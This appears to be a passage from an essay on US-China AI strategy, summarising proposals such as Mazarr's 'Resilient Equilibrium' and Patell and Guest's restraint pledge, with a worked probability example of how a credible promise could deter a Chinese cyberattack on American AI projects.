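Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, avoid falling decisively behind, and disperse and protect its data centres so an attack would gain little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience and don't try to restrict the pace of AI progress.

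Mazarr's plan depends on his view that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one country control. If he is right, MAIM's main threat is meant to prevent a danger that is unlikely to arise. But if such a moment does come, that is when a state would most want to break a promise not to attack. Mazarr concedes that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem. Dispersed and concealed data centres would also be harder to inspect.

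Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a different promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They identify two obstacles. A penalty that matters to the United States today might seem trivial once the country was overwhelmingly powerful, and American intentions could change with new leaders or as dominance came within reach. Public vows would not help much, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

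They find the promise more feasible when China is unsure about American capabilities and intentions. Suppose China sees a 50% chance that superintelligence would make domination possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it alone, and an 80% chance that Washington would then use it against China. The overall danger is 20%, as in the cyberattack example. If a partly convincing promise cut the 80% to 30%, the danger would fall to 7.5%. China would then gain 3.75 by halving the danger with a cyberattack, less than the 4 it would lose by attacking, so it would do better to leave the American project alone.
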